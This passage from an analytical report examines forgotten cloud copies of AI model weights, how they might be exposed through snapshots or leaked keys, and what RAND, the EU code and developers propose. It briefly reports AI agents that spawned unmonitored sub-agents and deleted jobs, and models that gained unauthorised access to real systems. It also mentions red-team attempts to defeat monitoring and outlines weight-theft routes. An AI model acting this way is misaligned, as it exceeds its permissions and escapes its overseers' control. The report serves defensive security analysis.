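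The restriction protects customers by keeping developers from reading customers' prompts, but it also keeps a developer from checking the deployment account for stray copies of its own weights. The developer has to rely on Amazon to do that. Amazon describes who can get into the account, but not which disks the servers use or whether anyone takes snapshots of them. It may well keep the weights off attached volumes.

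Bedrock's customers can create further copies. When a customer tunes a model, AWS makes a private copy. According to AWS's *Copy a customized or shared model to use in a Region* (2026), the tuned model is at first available only in the account and Region where the customer created it, but the customer can copy it to other Regions. An account that receives a shared model has to copy it before using it. A company that tunes one model, copies it to two more Regions and shares it with a second account that uses it would have at least four copies. These copies are part of the Bedrock service, so they wouldn't appear in the company's list of disk snapshots.

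In the third arrangement, the model runs in the customer's own environment. Poolside, an AI developer, has documented a setup where customers used its models through Bedrock, with the encrypted weights in a model deployment account. Poolside now calls that setup legacy. New deployments can run models on GPUs in the customer's own environment or connect to an outside service.

If the customer uses its own GPUs, the weights have to be on machines its staff control. The customer's backup rules may then apply to a model another company developed, and the developer might never learn that the snapshots exist. A customer that later stops using the model could delete the servers and their volumes and still have the weights in its backups.

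## What do the public findings suggest about weight copies nobody remembers?

The public findings make it fairly likely that some organisations hold copies of model weights that are missing from their inventories. They don't show how many, or whether a stranger could read any of them. The inference is stronger for smaller AI companies and for businesses that host other people's models than for the largest developers, at least some of which describe strict controls on their weights.

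### From public snapshots to private weights

The inference has four steps:

1. Many organisations have left copies of disks and databases where any AWS customer could read them.
2. Organisations like these probably also have private copies that they have lost track of, and more of those than public ones.
3. AI developers and their hosts use the same clouds and the same tools, so they probably have untracked copies too.
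4. Some of those copies contain model weights.

More than a decade of searches has established that the public copies exist. Everything after that is inference.

Private copies probably outnumber public ones, mainly because every snapshot starts out private and someone has to take an extra step to publish it. Suppose a company has lost track of 200 snapshots, and each has a 1% chance of having been made public. On average, two would be public, and outside researchers could not see the other 198.

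However, a public copy may still be tracked. A developer who shares a database snapshot by making it public for ten minutes knows exactly where it is. Researchers rarely learned whether an exposure came from careless sharing like this or from poor record-keeping. If most came from careless sharing, they would be poor evidence of untracked copies.

AI companies have probably lost track of some snapshots, as any business with thousands of cloud disks likely has. It is much more doubtful that any of those snapshots contain weights, because companies tend to keep closer track of their most valuable assets.

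### Why weights might be among the lost copies

Exposures have affected even large organisations that could presumably afford security staff. Morris found disks from large healthcare providers and technology companies, and the Croatian consultants found keys belonging to a Fortune 100 company.

Nightly backup rules also create many copies automatically, and the engineers working on a model may not know about those rules.

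AI agents can now make changes in a company's systems too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) describes an incident at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task, and it started other agents, one of which deleted a large number of jobs. Nobody was monitoring these agents, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs had disappeared. If the agent had made an extra copy of something instead, probably nobody would have noticed.

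The research organisation RAND assumes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the size of frontier models, the most advanced of their time, makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. That is reasonable for a download over a network, but Cinemark and Microsoft each failed to notice that they had exposed more data than many models take up.

Weights also end up in many places. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights while a model is in service, training tends to run on tightly controlled, purpose-built clusters, while serving has to spread across rented chips, shared data centres and distant sites. The weights stay the same over millions of requests, so a forgotten copy from six months ago may be identical to the model a company is selling today. Google DeepMind acknowledges in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that building a large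 model takes many teams and gives many people access to the weights.

A partner's settings can also differ from what a developer expects. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models could reach the internet because of a wrong setting in another organisation's test environment. A host could make a similar error with a backup rule or sharing setting, though this one did not involve stored weights.

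### Keys on forgotten disks

A forgotten disk can expose model weights even if it doesn't contain them. For example, an engineer might set up a small server with only an 8 GB disk. The server fetches a model from Amazon's S3 storage whenever it starts, using an access key saved in a settings file. She takes a snapshot of the disk, and the company later retires the server. If the snapshot becomes public, a stranger can read the key and use it to download the model from S3.

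The evidence fits a public snapshot that exposes a key to private weights better than one that contains the weights themselves. Researchers have found working keys in public machine images and, on GitHub, a token for an AI company's private models. Nobody has publicly shown the whole route from snapshot to key to weights.

RAND lists exposed credentials as one of 38 ways to attack a developer's weights. It cites dozens of Amazon administrator keys in public Python packages and an estimate that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes submitted to GitHub contain an unprotected secret.

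For the stranger to succeed, several things have to go right:

- The key must still work, as most of Security Café's did months after the first warnings.
- It must give access to the weights. A key that a website uses to store customers' photos normally wouldn't, but a root key for the right account would.
- The store must accept requests from outside the company's network.
- The download must finish before anyone stops it.

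A careful developer can make the last two very hard, for example by limiting outgoing data. A 2 TB model takes about 27 minutes to download at 10 gigabits per second but about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second, which gives the security team much longer to react. Some experts RAND interviewed thought such limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely hamper legitimate use.

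### Why weights might not be among them

The researchers mostly searched accounts that nobody would expect to hold a leading model. Security Café and Mitiga both focused on owners who had published few copies, so their results mainly describe small publishers and ordinary servers.

The presence of famous companies in the findings is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a large company has 1,000 cloud accounts and each has a 0.1% chance of exposing something, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. A small firm with one account and a 1% chance is ten times as likely to expose something per account, yet the large company is far more likely to appear in a researcher's results. The large company's weights would probably be in only a few of its accounts, quite possibly the best-run ones.

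Leading developers may also encrypt their weights. RAND puts weight encryption in the lowest of its five security levels. A later RAND report, on protecting developers' research insights, suggests that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" measures like those at the lower levels. If they encrypt every disk that holds weights, AWS won't let anyone make snapshots of those disks public.

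Anthropic describes ten controls on weights in its Risk Report of February 2026. The owners of the exposed snapshots probably had few of these:

- A second employee has to approve requests for access to weights.
- Technical rules prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter.
- Limits on outgoing data make it slower to move terabytes out, and easier to notice.
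- Sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved networks, even if the sender has a valid key.
- Privileged users of the company's cloud have to log in again every hour.

An old access key from a forgotten disk would be of little use against Anthropic if these controls work as described.

Developers also have much stronger reasons to track their weights than most owners have to track a backup. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. By contrast, the dating app whose database Mitiga found had already shut down. In an October 2023 statement quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI said it didn't distribute its proprietary and unreleased weights beyond itself and Microsoft. A company that shares its weights with only one partner has far fewer places to check than a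 retailer with thousands of servers.

Finally, a company that serves its models from built-in drives or from memory could have thousands of forgotten snapshots that contain no weights.

There is little evidence of actual losses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, though intruders accessed some incomplete weights at Fireworks AI the following autumn. RAND had earlier counted at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral, but it doesn't link either leak to a forgotten copy.

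This record is some evidence that leading models are not on public disks, since a researcher who found one would probably announce it. It is much weaker evidence about private copies, because a thief has good reason to keep quiet. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

The two cases apply to different companies and different models. Even at Anthropic, the strictest protections cover only the more capable models. In February 2026, the company's small commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, didn't require them. A forgotten copy is therefore more likely to contain a weaker model, or a customer's modified version of a public one, than a developer's most advanced system.

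### Why the scans give no rate for weights

The expected number of exposed weight copies is easy to write down:

expected exposures = number of untracked weight copies × chance that each becomes readable by outsiders

The scans measured neither of the two numbers on the right. The figures below are invented, but nothing in the scans rules out any of the rows:

| Untracked weight copies | Chance that each becomes readable | Expected exposures |
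|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 |

Security Café found 0.45 working Amazon keys per 100 public images. We can't apply this rate to weights, because we would need to know how often a private copy becomes public, and nobody can work that out without knowing how many private copies there are.

Morris's estimate of 750 to 1,250 exposed disk snapshots has the same problem. Morris would have seen the same public snapshots whether AWS customers had 10 million private ones at the time, which would mean roughly one in 10,000 was exposed, or a billion, which would mean roughly one in a million was.

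Even a reliable rate for ordinary snapshots wouldn't apply to weights, because developers may encrypt the disks that hold weights, keep them in restricted accounts or never take snapshots of them. But the rate for weights could also be higher, since a team rushing to launch a model might take shortcuts that a web team wouldn't.

The same average number of exposures can also come from very different risks. Suppose a backup rule has made 60 copies of a model and each has a 0.1% chance of becoming public. The expected number of exposures is 0.06 whether or not the copies become public independently. If they do, there is about a 5.8% chance that at least one becomes public. If a single faulty script would publish either all 60 or none, the chance of any exposure is 0.1%, but it would expose all 60. Copies made by the same rule usually have the same settings, so the second case may well be closer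 to the truth.

### Copies that never become public

An untracked copy can be dangerous even if it isn't public. An intruder who breaks into a company's cloud account can list its snapshots, including any the company has forgotten. An employee may also be able to reach a copy in a way nobody considered. For example, a backup administrator who can't open the main weight store might be allowed to restore any snapshot in the account, and could then read the weights from a snapshot that contains them.

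The measures that prevent public exposure don't necessarily help here:

| Measure | Against a stranger browsing public snapshots | Against an intruder or employee using an untracked private copy |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the disk | Stops public sharing on AWS | Helps only if the person can't use the key |
| Blocking public access | Stops it | Doesn't help |
| Limiting outgoing data | Doesn't help, because AWS makes the copy | Slows a download, but not sharing the snapshot with another account |
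| Requiring a second approver | Helps if changing the sharing setting needs approval | Helps only if the rule covers snapshots as well as the main store |
| Finding and deleting the copy | Stops it, if nobody has taken a copy yet | Stops it, if nobody has taken a copy yet |

Anthropic's rule against writing weights to storage outside its perimeter should prevent an employee from moving a model to a personal cloud account. But it might not prevent an automatic backup from making a snapshot in one of the company's own approved accounts, because that snapshot may be inside the perimeter. The description is too brief to tell whether Anthropic has a separate rule for snapshots.

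Anthropic also says its strictest current protections aren't designed to stop sophisticated insiders. It defines these as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

Private untracked copies are therefore probably the bigger problem for a well-run developer. Such a developer can prevent public snapshots almost completely with encryption and a couple of settings, but to deal with private copies it has to know where its weights are.

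### What RAND recommends

RAND treats extra copies as a separate route for stealing weights. It describes backups and research copies that a team makes on purpose but that the security team doesn't know about or doesn't protect properly. It also describes copies that survive by accident without anyone knowing they exist, such as a checkpoint saved during training or a researcher's temporary copy. RAND warns that such a copy can undo otherwise comprehensive security.

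RAND's examples don't involve AI models. They include a stolen government laptop with records on 17.5 million veterans and service members, database backups that Uber kept in a less secure environment, and a USB stick that a Heathrow Airport employee dropped in the street. So RAND is also drawing conclusions about weights from other organisations' lost data, and its list isn't independent proof that untracked weight copies exist. However, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies, and their opinions on this kind of attack varied relatively little.

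Its recommendations become stricter as the expected attackers become more capable:

| Security level | Intended to stop | Main advice on copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Encrypt weights and log access to them |
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Store weights only on servers, never on laptops, and gather all copies on a limited number of monitored systems |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Manage weight storage centrally, and let staff use weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
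| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Isolate the storage and use hardware to limit how fast data can leave |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Keep weights on a completely isolated network, except those in production use |

The second level contains the most relevant rule. RAND accepts that a company's network may hold several untracked copies, for instance because researchers copied the weights to another server. It says every copy needs the same protection as the main one, and the company must either prevent copies that break the rules or search for them regularly. RAND calls centralising the copies critical because many other protections depend on it.

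This advice is practical, but following it doesn't produce a complete list of copies. A regular search finds only recognisable files, and someone has to restore or read a snapshot to see the files inside. RAND also describes a search of the organisation's own network, which might not include a host's accounts.

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed about how many people should be able to access the weights. Some thought a developer had to cut the number drastically, perhaps to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable.

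### Can developers list every copy?

On paper, the European Union has gone further than RAND's second level. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to keep a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where the parameters of unreleased models are stored, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. They must also prevent unauthorised copying to devices they don't manage. "Unreleased" presumably means the public can't download the weights, in which case the rule would cover commercial models that customers use online.

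The code is voluntary. Developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Smaller AI companies and many hosts, where untracked copies seem more likely, may therefore fall outside that chapter.

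A registry can also look complete when it isn't. For example, it might list an approved server but omit the nightly snapshots of that server's disk because nobody thought to add them.

The developers' statements mostly describe policy. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes giving people access only when they need it and having a dedicated team monitor how they use it. That team could see who opened the weights without knowing about every backup. Anthropic's February report lists its models and the services that offer them, but not where the copies are. Its ten controls restrict access to weights and the movement of data, and none is described as a search for existing copies.

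Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026. According to rud.is, it listed ten controls, but the public version left out the caveats on six of them and didn't say which six. Withholding these details makes sense because they could help a thief, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how well the controls work. The company also planned to collect logs of all critical AI development activity and have AI analyse them for security threats, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by thezvi. Such logs could reveal new copies as people or programs make them, but not necessarily existing ones.

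A different failure at Anthropic is a good reason not to rely only on a company's own account of its safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to block dangerous biology requests were off for all traffic from its outside feedback contractors. The setting that turned them off also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic published its February report during this period without knowing about the gap, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the August report as a correction. Nobody took any weights, but the company had sincerely described a protection that was missing from part of its operations, and the same could happen with a rule about copies of weights.

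Outsiders have checked some of Anthropic's work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on the risks of automated AI research. A METR employee also spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI use and found several new weaknesses. Neither description mentions anyone asking Anthropic to list every copy of a model and then searching for others.

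Cloud hosts make such a check harder. Anthropic offers its main models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, and developers can't search Amazon's Bedrock accounts themselves. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical post by an outsider, argues that a developer's weights are no more secure than the companies that supply its computing power. Anthropic's deputy head of security, Jason Clinton, left a note on the post, but the author wasn't sure how to interpret it. The general point seems right for copies, because a developer with perfect records of its own accounts could still have an incomplete list of where its weights are stored.

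Keeping weights in fewer places would make the task easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes confining a model to a small number of data centres, with strong security that another party could verify. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes purpose-built sites that could resist the most capable states. RAND thinks developers could build these sites with existing technology. However, it recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because their limited connections and fixed software make them unsuitable for many ordinary services.
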